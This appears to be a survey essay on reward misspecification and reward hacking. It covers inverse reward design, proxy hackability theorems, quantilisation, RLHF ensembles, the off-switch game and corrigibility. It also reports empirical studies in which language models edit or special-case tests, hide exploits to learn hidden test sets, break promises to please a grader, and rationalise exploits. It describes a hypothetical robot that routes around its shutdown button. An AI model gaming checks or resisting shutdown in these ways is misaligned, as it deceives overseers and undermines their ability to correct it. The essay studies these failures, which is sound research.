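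In later tests by the same group, writing a separate reward for each environment had the clearest advantage when each environment contained three or four of the five kinds of terrain. With only two kinds, the problem was easy either way, and with all five, each separate reward was as hard to write as a single reward for all of them. Regret was also lower in environments where few rewards would produce the desired route. Finding a reward that works in such an environment takes more effort, but it rules out more alternatives.

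Mindermann and colleagues have the system choose what to ask. In the plane ticket example, Alice's finished reward contains no information about night flights. The system can offer her two rewards that both ignore stops, one leading to a 6-dollar night flight and the other to an 8-dollar day flight. Her choice between them is evidence of how much she minds flying at night, even though she would freely choose neither flight. A free choice among three possible rewards identifies only her favourite, so it has three possible outcomes, while a series of comparisons can reveal any of six complete orderings.

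To find useful questions, the system prefers those whose answers it cannot predict but about which Alice herself would be sure. In formal terms, it maximises

H(answer) − E[H(answer | true reward)],

where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The subtracted term keeps it from asking about options between which Alice would just toss a coin. In simulations, small questions led to better choices in new environments than repeated free choices from the full set, after as few as five questions. But the designers in these tests were simulated, and questions cannot help with something that is missing from every training environment, such as the lava.

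Additional evidence can also conflict. Suppose one team's reward leads the boat to finish on the second course and another team's reward leads it to the target. If we start with equal probabilities for winning, points and "both equally", and combine the two rewards as before, "both equally" gets a probability of 0.54 and the others get 0.23 each. That may be right, or one team may have made a mistake or copied the game's score, and no one wants the compromise. The calculation leaves out this second possibility because it assumes that both teams share one intention and are equally reliable. Someone has to find out how each reward came about before deciding how much weight to give it.

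### Corrections and silence

A designer who sees a system gaming its reward will often change the reward, and the change can be better evidence of what they want than the original reward was. In the opening example, the choice of the game's score favoured the view that the designer wanted points over the view that they wanted the race finished, by 3 to 1. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after watching the boat circle, a designer who wanted the race finished would have an 80 percent chance of changing the reward, and one who wanted points would have a 4 percent chance. A change then favours finishing by 20 to 1, and the two pieces of evidence together favour it by about 7 to 1. The change is more informative because the designer now knows about the circling, which they had overlooked when they chose the score.

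The designer's reason for changing a reward affects what we can infer from the change. Knox and colleagues consider two kinds of revision legitimate. A designer may adjust a separate shaping reward to help the system learn, which is no evidence of a new aim. A designer may also correct the reward after the system's behaviour changes their understanding of what counts as success. That correction shows what the designer wants now, but perhaps not what they wanted at the start. Many revisions have no such clear basis. In Hungry Thirsty, only about half of the experts ever named a fault before they changed their reward.

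The last reward a designer settles on is not always the best one they tried. Booth and colleagues looked at 22 experts who had tried several rewards and ended with one that worked at least in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had discarded an earlier reward that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. A reader would learn more from the drafts and the reasons for each change than from the final version alone, but such records rarely appear in print. Knox and colleagues found a full description of the reward and the related settings in only one of ten papers, and had to ask the researchers for the missing details. They also suspect that published driving rewards show no disastrous loopholes because designers found and closed them before publication. If so, the published rewards leave out the most informative part of their history.

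The size of a penalty may be less informative than its existence. *Punishment*, a set of experiments on whether people treat punishment as an incentive or as communication, found that people expect a punishment that sends a message but leaves the offender no worse off to work as well as one that makes the offender worse off. If designers think the same way, a penalty of 1 for circling may mean only that circling is wrong. A reader who treated the penalty as an amount to weigh against rewards would conclude that circling is acceptable whenever it earns more than 1.

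How strongly a missing correction suggests that a designer accepts a behaviour depends on how likely she was to notice it. Knox and colleagues quote an earlier paper on AI safety according to which leaving something out of a reward "implicitly expresses indifference" to it. This is true of a system that maximises the reward, but not necessarily of the designer. Suppose a designer who minds a behaviour always corrects it if she notices it, and notices it 90 percent of the time. She leaves it uncorrected with probability 0.1, while a designer who doesn't mind always leaves it uncorrected, so the missing correction favours indifference by 10 to 1. If she would notice only 10 percent of the time, the ratio falls to 1/0.9, or about 1.1. If she could not have noticed at all, the ratio is 1.

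In one real case, a policy trained with the automated rewards scored well at scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. Force is hard to see on video. On these care tasks, the raters' judgments of success had a correlation of only 0.36 with the benchmark's score, compared with 0.78 on simpler tasks such as pressing a button. If someone watched the scratching on video and didn't complain, their silence would not be evidence that such force was acceptable.

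If a designer leaves a reward unchanged, that is stronger evidence that it matches their intentions when someone has searched for its faults. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) proposes that the system search for environments likely to expose a fault in the current reward and show them to the designer, who can then revise it. Some of the most useful environments did not look difficult. In one, a self-driving car crashed on an almost empty road with two other cars. The method led to better rewards than showing environments at random or choosing those that seemed hardest. But the designer in these tests was a simulation with access to the true reward, and a person would have to recognise each fault themselves.

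## Whether uncertainty about the reward prevents gaming

A system that treats its reward as evidence ends up with several possibilities for what its designer intended, and it still has to choose what to do. In the simplified boat race, the written reward left three intentions with a probability of about 0.32 each and a fourth, that the designer wanted the boat to lose, with about 0.04. Now suppose the boat is on a new course with a lagoon, where it can either finish, for 1 win and 1 point, or circle in the lagoon, for 0 wins and 10 points.

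| Intention | Probability | Value of finishing | Value of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning | 0.32 | 1 | 0 |
| Points | 0.32 | 1 | 10 |
| Both equally | 0.32 | 1 | 5 |
| Losing | 0.04 | −1 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.9 | 4.8 |

A boat that maximises its average value across the possible rewards will circle instead of finishing. Its uncertainty makes no difference because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, averaging over possible rewards gives the same plan as using a single average reward. The average reward is 0.44 for a win and 0.48 for a point, so any loop worth at least 2 points beats finishing. Even strong evidence for the right intention may not be enough. An observer who is 99 percent sure that the designer wants wins, and assigns a 1 percent chance to points, would still circle if it could collect more than 100 points, which is possible because a boat can circle for a long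 time.

The cautious alternative is to judge each option by the intention under which it does worst. Over the three tied intentions, finishing is always worth 1 and the loop may be worth 0, so the boat finishes. If the boat also keeps the fourth intention, the wish to lose, which has a probability of 4 percent, finishing may be worth −1 while the loop is never worth less than 0, so the boat circles instead. The Lavaland robot planned against a random sample from its posterior. If the boat did the same, its choice would depend partly on luck, because a sample of 10 would include the wish to lose about 36 percent of the time and a sample of 50 about 89 percent.

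The same posterior can therefore lead to gaming or prevent it, depending on the decision rule. Inverse reward design supplies only the posterior.

### The reference point

The wish to lose causes trouble partly because the table measures everything against idling, which is worth 0 under every intention. Moving the zero does not affect a boat that maximises the average, but it can change what a cautious boat does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if one particular action is set as the zero, a cautious robot will always take that action unless another action is better under every intention it considers.

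| Values measured against | Worst case for finishing | Worst case for the loop | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | −1 | 0 | Loop or idling |
| The loop | −9 | 0 | Loop |
| Finishing, as in training | 0 | −1 | Finishing |

Inverse Reward Design compares three reference points in Lavaland, which are the robot's starting state, its average behaviour in training, and everything it could do on the new map. A robot that uses its starting state tends to stay where it is when it is very unsure about the reward. Training behaviour worked best, which the paper attributes to the similarity between the training and test maps. It says the right choice will probably vary from case to case. Training behaviour is also the right reference point for the boat, since finishing is still possible on the new course.

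They also found it much safer for the robot to assume the worst case separately at each step than over a whole route. The robot has only a small sample of the designer's possible intentions. Judging whole routes works only if a single intention in the sample penalizes every kind of dangerous terrain, whereas judging each step requires only that at least one intention penalizes each kind.

A robot that avoids outcomes that would be bad under some possible intention will also avoid good surprises. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold. If the boat found a short cut that brought 2 wins and no points, a designer who cared about winning would be delighted, but the boat would not take it because a designer who cared about points would lose 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer will be key to using the posterior well.

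### When a proxy can be gamed

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, work out when one reward is a safe substitute for another. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, so that switching from one policy to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. A pair that only one of the reward functions ranks as equal doesn't count.

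In their example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic, 1 for the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen is safe, because it never ranks a combination above one the owner prefers. A proxy that rewards only the attic is unsafe, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Small differences in the owner's values also matter. If the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives 1 for each room is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy is unsafe, because it ranks the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, above the kitchen alone.

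Proxies of this kind stop being safe once the robot can act at random. Suppose the robot has a 0.9 probability of cleaning the attic and never cleans anything else. This is worth 0.9 to the owner, and it also scores 0.9 under the proxy that leaves out the kitchen. A clean kitchen is worth 1 to the owner but scores 0 under the proxy, so the kitchen is the better option for the owner and the attic is the better option under the proxy.

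Skalse and colleagues prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, if neither reward gives every policy the same value, the pair is unhackable only if both rewards rank every policy identically. Unhackable means that no change of policy raises one reward and lowers the other. The theorem covers the set of all policies that choose actions, possibly at random, from the current state alone. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Unless two such sums increase in exactly the same direction, some small change raises one and lowers the other. The result still holds when only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy, or nearly deterministic, are considered, because each of these sets still includes small changes in every direction. With a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic ones, there is always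 an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that at least two of the policies differ in how often they visit states and take actions.

The theorem applies directly to a system that averages over its uncertainty, since the average reward is a single reward function. Unless that average ranks all policies exactly as the designer would, it can be gamed. Taking the worst case at each step, the method that did best in Lavaland, also produces a single reward function, so the theorem applies there too. The theorem does not apply directly to taking the worst case over whole routes, which need not correspond to any reward for individual states.

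But a proxy that can be gamed may never be gamed in practice. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, partly because it treats both kinds of disagreement alike. If a dishwashing robot could solve climate change, doing so would earn it little proxy reward and much true reward. That makes the proxy hackable, even though the robot is very unlikely to discover this while learning to wash dishes. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every possible policy, but it does not predict which policies training will find.

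*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) proposes a definition closer to the way people use rewards. Given a *base policy*, some ordinary way of behaving, a reward is a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this the less strict definition. The definition also fits the assumption about designers that underlies inverse reward design.

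One example is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of many human drivers. A higher average speed means shorter journeys, but only when people drive normally. Cars trained to maximise average speed block the motorway slip roads, so motorway traffic moves freely while everybody on the slip roads waits indefinitely.

Their main theorem limits how much damage a departure from the base policy can do. Let *r* be the correlation, and let D measure how far the new policy's visits to states and actions depart from those of the base policy (D is the chi-squared divergence, which grows very quickly when the new policy often does something the base policy rarely does). With each gain measured in standard deviations of the corresponding reward under the base policy,

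true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × D)) / *r*.

If the correlation between the proxy and true rewards is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 1, a departure of D = 1 from the base policy guarantees a true gain of at least (1 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.5. At D = 4, the bound falls to −0.25, which does not guarantee any improvement. The theorem also requires that the new policy only do things the base policy has some chance of doing, so it does not cover a new policy that takes a robot into lava if the base policy never touches lava.

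Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that maximises the proxy reward minus a penalty for departing from the base policy. The table shows the true reward in four simulated environments, using the better of two versions of the penalty. In the tomato world, one cell makes every plant look watered.

| Environment | Base policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the proxy with penalty | Trained on the true reward |
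|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty's effect also depends on what it measures. Developers of language models usually penalise changes in the choice of action at each step. In the glucose simulation, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time was close to the base policy by that measure, but the patients' glucose ended up far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes in the states that the policy reaches prevented this.

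These are large improvements over training on the proxy alone, although in the pandemic case the penalty also prevented most of the possible improvement. The figures are for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward, which a designer could not observe in practice. The correlation *r*, which the theorem uses to set that strength, also depends on the true reward. But the method worked over a fairly wide range of strengths, so a rough guess might be enough.

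### Choosing at random among good options

Quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, requires no knowledge of the designer's intention. The agent sets a reward threshold and picks at random among all the options above it, rather than taking the option with the highest reward. In the version that Everitt and colleagues analyse, the agent visits every state, chooses one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

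Their guarantee is for the easy environments described earlier, in which high rewards are common, with at most *q* of *n* states corrupt. At least (1 − δ)*n* states then have a reward of δ or more, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most *q*/((1 − δ)*n*). Otherwise the agent gets a true reward of at least δ. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(*q*/*n*), which limits the regret per step to

1 − (1 − √(*q*/*n*))².

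With one corrupt state in 1,000, the threshold is about 0.97 and at least 31 states are above it. The agent has roughly a 3 percent chance of choosing the corrupt state, and its regret is at most about 0.06. With 2 corrupt rooms in 100, its regret is at most 0.26, while the agents that maximised reward or treated it as evidence could have a regret of 0.99.

Random choice helps because it seldom lands on the corrupt states that a maximiser seeks out, but the agent must choose randomly among states rather than actions. Many learning algorithms occasionally take a random action to explore. If there are two states and all but one of the available actions lead to the corrupt one, such an agent will spend nearly all its time there, while a quantiliser picks each state with equal probability.

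Quantilisation is hard to apply to whole courses of behaviour for the same reason. The boat can circle in the lagoon in countless slightly different ways that all score highly, so a random choice among high-scoring routes would usually be another loop. Everitt and colleagues handle this by requiring that the candidate policies earn their reward in different states. Finding such policies means estimating the value of every possible policy, and they describe this version as unsuitable for practical use.

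### Disagreement as a warning

Recent work applies similar ideas to language models. Developers often train these on scores from a reward model, a network that has learned from people's comparisons of answers. To estimate how far to trust a reward model's scores, developers commonly train several reward models and see where they disagree. They can then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement.

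Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that all three rules approximate a single formula. If *r* is the uncertain reward and E is the average over its possible values, the cautious reward is

−τ log E[exp(−*r*/τ)],

where τ is the strength of the penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour. As τ grows, the formula approaches the average, and as τ shrinks, it approaches the worst case. Cutting the formula short after its second term gives the average minus the variance divided by 2τ.

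With finishing as the reference point, the formula chooses the loop for the boat if τ is above about 0.9 and finishing if τ is below that. The shortened version chooses finishing for any τ below about 2.1. It is more cautious because it penalizes variance, even when the variance comes from the chance that the loop is much *better* than finishing. Someone still has to set τ, which replaces the choice between averaging and the worst case.

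All these rules assume that the models disagree where they are wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) explicitly assumes that the expected error in the reward is no larger than some increasing function of two kinds of disagreement, among the system's own value estimates and among human raters. The method gives less weight to rewards where either kind is high. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer incidents of reward hacking than with standard methods, and almost no safety violations even with noisy ratings. But the three raters were simulated, so the experiments provide little evidence about whether people disagree when a reward is wrong.

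When a reward is badly chosen, there is little reason to expect the models in an ensemble to disagree. Models trained on the score in CoastRunners would all assign the lagoon a high value, because it does earn a high score. They would share an error because the score was the wrong thing to learn. Reward models trained on the same human comparisons can also share a mistake. Ensembles are good at detecting unfamiliar inputs on which their predictions are unreliable, but this is a narrower problem than specification gaming. An ensemble also takes more computation to train or run than a single model, as *UMM-RM* (2025) notes in its overview of such methods.

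The novelty of an answer can warn that its reward is unreliable, even without an ensemble. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies systems that write many answers to a question and keep the one the reward model scores highest. The more answers they write, the more likely one of them is to exploit a fault in the reward model. The method trains a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, and lowers the scores of answers where the prediction fails. In tests on school mathematics, this worked much better than predicting the output of a random network, the usual measure of novelty.

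However, more caution can make gaming worse. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studies language models that first learn from a fixed set of data and then continue to train on fresh attempts. It reports that more conservative training in the first stage, which keeps a model closer to its starting point, led to more reward hacking that exploits unfamiliar inputs in the second. Developers generally assume that this kind of training makes the second stage safer.

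### Waiting for permission

Averaging over possible rewards is equivalent to using their average only if the system cannot learn more about the reward before it acts. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) bases an argument for safety on the case where it can. In the game, a robot is considering an action but does not know U, the action's value to a person. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

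A rational person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Waiting therefore gives the robot the benefit of every good action and saves it from every bad one. Its incentive to wait, compared with its next best choice, is the smaller of two quantities:

- the average of U over all cases, counting negative values as 0
- the average of −U over all cases, counting positive values as 0.

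The robot expects to do at least as well by waiting for the person's decision as by acting immediately or switching itself off. It expects to do better than with either alternative if it thinks the action might be good and might be bad. For this to hold, the robot has to believe that the person's decision depends on U, the action's value to the person. If it thinks the switch goes off at random, it gains nothing by waiting.

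A boat that maximises its average gain across the designer's possible intentions would game its reward if left alone, but it prefers to ask first. Suppose the boat goes back to finishing the race if the designer refuses the loop. Compared with finishing, the loop is worth −1 to a designer who wants wins, 9 to one who wants points, 4 to one who wants both and 1 to one who wants to lose. Circling at once gains 3.87 on average. If the boat instead proposes the loop and waits for an answer, a designer who wants wins refuses, which avoids the loss of 1 and raises the average gain to 4.19.

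The preference is fragile because it depends on the designer answering correctly. Suppose her error rate is the same whatever the stakes. If it exceeds about 7 percent, the boat does better to circle without asking. At 10 percent, the boat still expects to gain 0.37 from circling after she refuses, even though it treats her refusal as evidence, as intended, because the refusal might be a mistake and the possible gain is large.

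Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this trade-off with a self-driving car that takes a toddler to nursery school. The car is fairly sure what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge, so giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. They prove that a robot certain of the person's preferences will wait only if the person is perfectly rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a matching result in a version where the person sends a message about her preferences. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

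### A robot with the wrong model

The off-switch result also assumes that the robot's probabilities are right. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if they are wrong. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a robot tries to satisfy a person while learning what she wants. In Carey's example, the robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 to one kind of person and −50 to another. The two kinds are equally common. There is a 10 percent chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the robot to believe the −50 is +54.

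Being uncertain which kind of person it has met doesn't help the faulty robot. It values the risky action at either 2 or 54 and the safe one at 1, so nothing the person does can make it choose the safe one. In 5 percent of cases the risky action loses 50, which lowers the average by 2.5. Nothing else in the game is worth more than 2, so the person loses on average whatever she orders. A shutdown button doesn't change this, because the faulty robot has no reason to obey it. Carey adds that a wrong prior would cause the same problem after trivial changes to the example.

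If the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command, the person can order the safe action and press the button if the robot disobeys. This yields 1 in nine cases out of ten and 0 in the tenth, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route on which the button does not work, the faulty robot will take it. Giving the robot a large reward for shutting down makes even the sound robot shut itself down. Giving it exactly the reward it would have received by continuing works if the detour reduces its reward, but fails if the detour increases its reward even trivially, for instance by letting it reuse the button's parts.

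The sign error is crude, and testing might well catch it, but it matters because it lies outside everything the robot is uncertain about. Carey argues that a robot would have to be uncertain about everything that could possibly matter before its uncertainty could replace a working off switch, and that reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable. The boat's observer had the same problem with a designer who minded fires, because that intention was not among the candidates. A hard-coded shutdown requires programmers to get only one small part of the system right, although in Carey's example even that fails when the robot can avoid the button.

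*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) describes a related difficulty for agents that are unsure which state they are in and maximise expected reward under their beliefs. In its model, shutting down earns zero reward forever, while even states that people consider catastrophic earn a small positive proxy reward. Such an agent has no reason to shut down when it is unsure whether it is in a catastrophe, because continuing earns more reward either way.

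### When the system has nothing left to learn

Critics also object that a system will defer only while it expects to learn something from it. The mathematics of the off-switch game supports this objection, because the robot's incentive to wait shrinks to nothing as its uncertainty about U does. If the boat were 99 percent sure that the designer wanted points and 1 percent sure that the designer wanted it to win, it would wait only for a designer who made fewer than about one mistake in 900 decisions.

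This is harmless if the system has learned the right intention and knows as much about the world as the person does. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that the second condition may fail, since a robot can know exactly what someone wants and still be unaware of a fact that makes its plan disastrous. *Human Control* (2023) lists conditions under which a cooperative learner of this kind is sure to respect a shutdown request. They include that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the system knows everything the person has observed, and few real systems will meet either of these.

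The objection is most serious when the system has learned the wrong intention. In the earlier calculation that treated the designer's oversight as approval of circling, the leading hypothesis became that she wanted points, and the probability that she wanted the boat to win fell to 0.04. A boat with those beliefs would let her stop it only if she were very reliable, even though she would be right to stop it.

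Deference can also end while the system is still uncertain. Take the boat whose designer is wrong 10 percent of the time. If her mistakes are independent, a second refusal is new evidence, and the two refusals together are enough to make the boat finish the race. But suppose the boat assigns a 10 percent probability to her having a fixed blind spot about lagoons, and otherwise expects her to judge them correctly. After her first refusal it can predict all the others, so they have a likelihood ratio of 1, and its expected gain from circling stays at 0.37 however many times she refuses.

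## Systems that know the intention from other sources

The boat could learn what its designer wanted only from her reward and her refusals. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing before they receive any reward, and most of their tasks come with written instructions. METR contrasts them with the agent in CoastRunners, which could not have known that it was gaming anything because it had no general knowledge of what the game's objects represented or how people meant to play it. Current language models can describe which behaviours their designers would object to, and why.

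This knowledge could supply the prior that inverse reward design lacked. Alice's reward gave no evidence about lava, but a model trained on text about lava can infer what she would probably think of it. Such a system has evidence of the intention besides the reward, and that evidence is often better. But Dharna and colleagues argue that models with this background knowledge have not closed the gap between what people want and what they specify, and can make the resulting failures worse.

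### Gaming against stated wishes

After o3 planned to game one task, METR asked it whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" 10 times out of 10. On some other tasks, it reliably answered that its gaming was what the user intended.

METR also tried telling the model beforehand, by adding different sentences to the instructions for a code-optimisation task. It ran each version 20 times and counted how often o3 described a plan to game the task in its first response. Rogero (2026) reproduces the results in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey from the research institute MIRI.

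| Added to the instructions | Runs with a plan to game |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% |
| Use only methods the task's designer probably intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because the script will help research on Alzheimer's disease | 70% |

Compared with the original instructions, none of these sentences changed the count by more than 3 runs out of 20, which could be chance. They should have helped a lot if o3 had gamed the task only because it didn't know what the designer wanted. METR suggests that a model may see such tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge, and it concedes that the medical story was probably an obvious contrivance. People who attempted METR's tasks were paid for high scores and could also have cheated, but METR knows of only one who gamed a task in a similar way.

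In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from two existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. In the *one-off* version, a single test expects a wrong answer. In the *conflicting* version, the correct test stays and a second test requires a different answer to the same question. The models were told to follow the description, so they could pass the tests only by violating their instructions.

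GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off versions and 54 percent of the conflicting versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, which consists of repairs to real software projects. It passed only 2.9 percent of the one-off versions of 103 self-contained problems from LiveCodeBench. Some models edited the tests after being told not to. Others wrote code that recognised the test, or returned an object that counted as equal to anything. The models cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy, so lack of ability does not explain the cheating.

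The rates depended heavily on the instructions and on what else the model could do. All the figures below are for conflicting tests.

| Change | Model and tasks | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, LiveCodeBench | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | o3, LiveCodeBench | over 85% | 33% |
| Strict instructions instead of loose ones | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 66% | 54% |
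| An option to report the fault and stop | GPT-5, SWE-bench | 54% | 9% |
| An option to report the fault and stop | o3, SWE-bench | 49% | 12% |

The loosest instructions asked the model to follow the description and pass all the tests. It couldn't do both, so cheating under these instructions is weak evidence that it ignored a wish it knew about. The strictest instructions told the model to stop if a test was wrong and not to tailor the code to the tests. GPT-5's 54 percent cheating rate on SWE-bench was measured under similarly strict instructions, so it is much better evidence.

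A model can report a contradiction only if it notices it, so GPT-5's use of the option to report faults indicates that it could notice most of the faults it would otherwise have exploited. Without the option, it had to keep submitting answers and being told that they had failed. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

### What a model's answer proves

o3's ten answers of "no" show that it can recognise a plan as unwanted when someone asks. They don't show that it had this in mind when it made the plan. The question invites suspicion, and a model may work out the answer only on hearing it. To use invented numbers, suppose a model that knew all along would answer "no" 95 percent of the time and one that realised only when asked would do so 90 percent of the time. Each "no" then favours earlier knowledge by 1.06 to 1. Even ten independent answers would favour it by only about 1.7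 to 1, and ten answers about the same plan from the same model are not independent.

A "yes" is just as hard to interpret, because the model may be defending itself or may sincerely disagree about what the user wanted. According to Rogero, Kunvar Thaman found an explicit written rationale in 72 percent of gaming episodes in a 2026 benchmark, and suggests that models often present exploits as legitimate problem-solving. Zhong and colleagues describe a case in which Claude Opus 4.1 was supposed to stop some database code from using outdated names. Instead, it gave the outdated name priority, as the altered test required, and justified this as backward compatibility. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task.

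A model's answer can also be an attempt to score well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) quotes a model's reasoning that it should side with users because graders will reward that. Anyone who saw only the model's choice would conclude that it cared about users.

Evidence from inside the network avoids some of these problems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. This shows that the representation affected what the model did, which the model's answers to questions could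 not show.

### Changing what a model believes about the grader

A model that aims to please the grader (the automated process that scores its work) and one that aims to do what people intend behave identically as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To tell the two apart, Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI changed what models believed by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing tasks at any cost while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty, and in the other copy's documents these preferences were reversed.

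Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its programming task. The researchers applied the method to an early and a late checkpoint (saved states of the model) from an o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty |
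|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint mostly did what it believed the grader wanted. When the grader wanted honesty, it was honest, even though the leadership wanted the task finished. In one transcript, it recalls the leadership's ban on broken promises, reasons that the grader will run the tests, and breaks the promise. A model that simply valued honesty, or simply valued finishing, would have treated its promise the same way in both cases.

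The documents mainly lowered the rate at which the late checkpoint broke its promise. That rate was close to 87 percent before the checkpoint read any of them, and it fell when the checkpoint believed that the grader rewards honesty. The released version of o3 also had safety training, so these rates do not apply to it. The same pattern appeared in a second task, which involved falsifying reports, and in choices as trivial as single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, though the increase was weak or uncertain in some sets.

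The researchers checked the method on models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

These results make it harder to maintain that o3 acquired only habits of gaming. A fixed habit would not depend on what the grader wants, and the late checkpoint's behaviour clearly did. But the results do not refute Turner's claim that training does not by default produce systems that seek reward for its own sake. By the researchers' definition, a reward-seeker may pursue the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the experiment cannot distinguish these motives.

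An earlier version of the experiment failed because the documents described only one party's preferences, and the models drew conclusions about the others' preferences. For example, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style of code, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that aims to serve users may infer from a grader's preferences that users share them. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, and they made the parties' preferences conflict to rule it out. It was a problem for their experiment, but it is also an instance of treating reward as evidence of what people want. The models did this with written descriptions of preferences, and the experiment does not show that they interpret the rewards that change their weights.

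### A score that depends on what the task meant

A researcher who reads a score faces the same problem as the system that earns it. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tried to measure this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to learn what a hidden test set contained. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

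| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

In an invented example, a model makes ten attempts at long tasks. It succeeds honestly in two, cheats successfully in five and fails in three. The success rate for these same runs is 20 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 40 percent if the researchers discard the runs with cheating, since two of the remaining five succeeded.

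The scoring program's output is the same in every row. To choose between the rows, METR needs a judgment about what the tasks' designers wanted. Its definition of cheating includes such a judgment, covering the use of evaluation bugs or disallowed strategies as opposed to solving the task "within the expected evaluation constraints". Even the standard treatment, which counts cheating as failure, can overestimate the model's abilities because undetected cheating still counts as success. It can also underestimate them because the model might have been able to solve some of the tasks without cheating. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

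Sometimes the designers' intention is open to question. Rogero reports that Cursor, a company that makes programming software, had another model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as retrieving a known solution instead of working one out. A programmer who looked up an existing fix would usually be doing the job well, so the same behaviour counts as gaming only because the benchmark is supposed to measure something else.

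Systems may focus more on the scorer than on the task. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that OpenAI agents' attack on the company Hugging Face in July 2026 seemed to be aimed mainly at understanding how the scorer worked, not at stealing answers.

### Instructions as evidence

*Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022) covers instructions and rewards with one theory. The second listener in inverse reward design came from linguistics, and this paper applies reward design to language. In this theory, a speaker chooses words to produce certain behaviour in the listener, just as a designer chooses a proxy to produce certain behaviour in a robot.

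In their simulations, the best kind of utterance depends on the speaker's *horizon*, or how far ahead the speaker is thinking. Speakers who have one known situation in mind tend to give instructions ("turn left here"), while those who think about unknown future situations tend to describe what is valuable ("shade matters more than distance"). The listener has to infer the horizon together with the speaker's goals.

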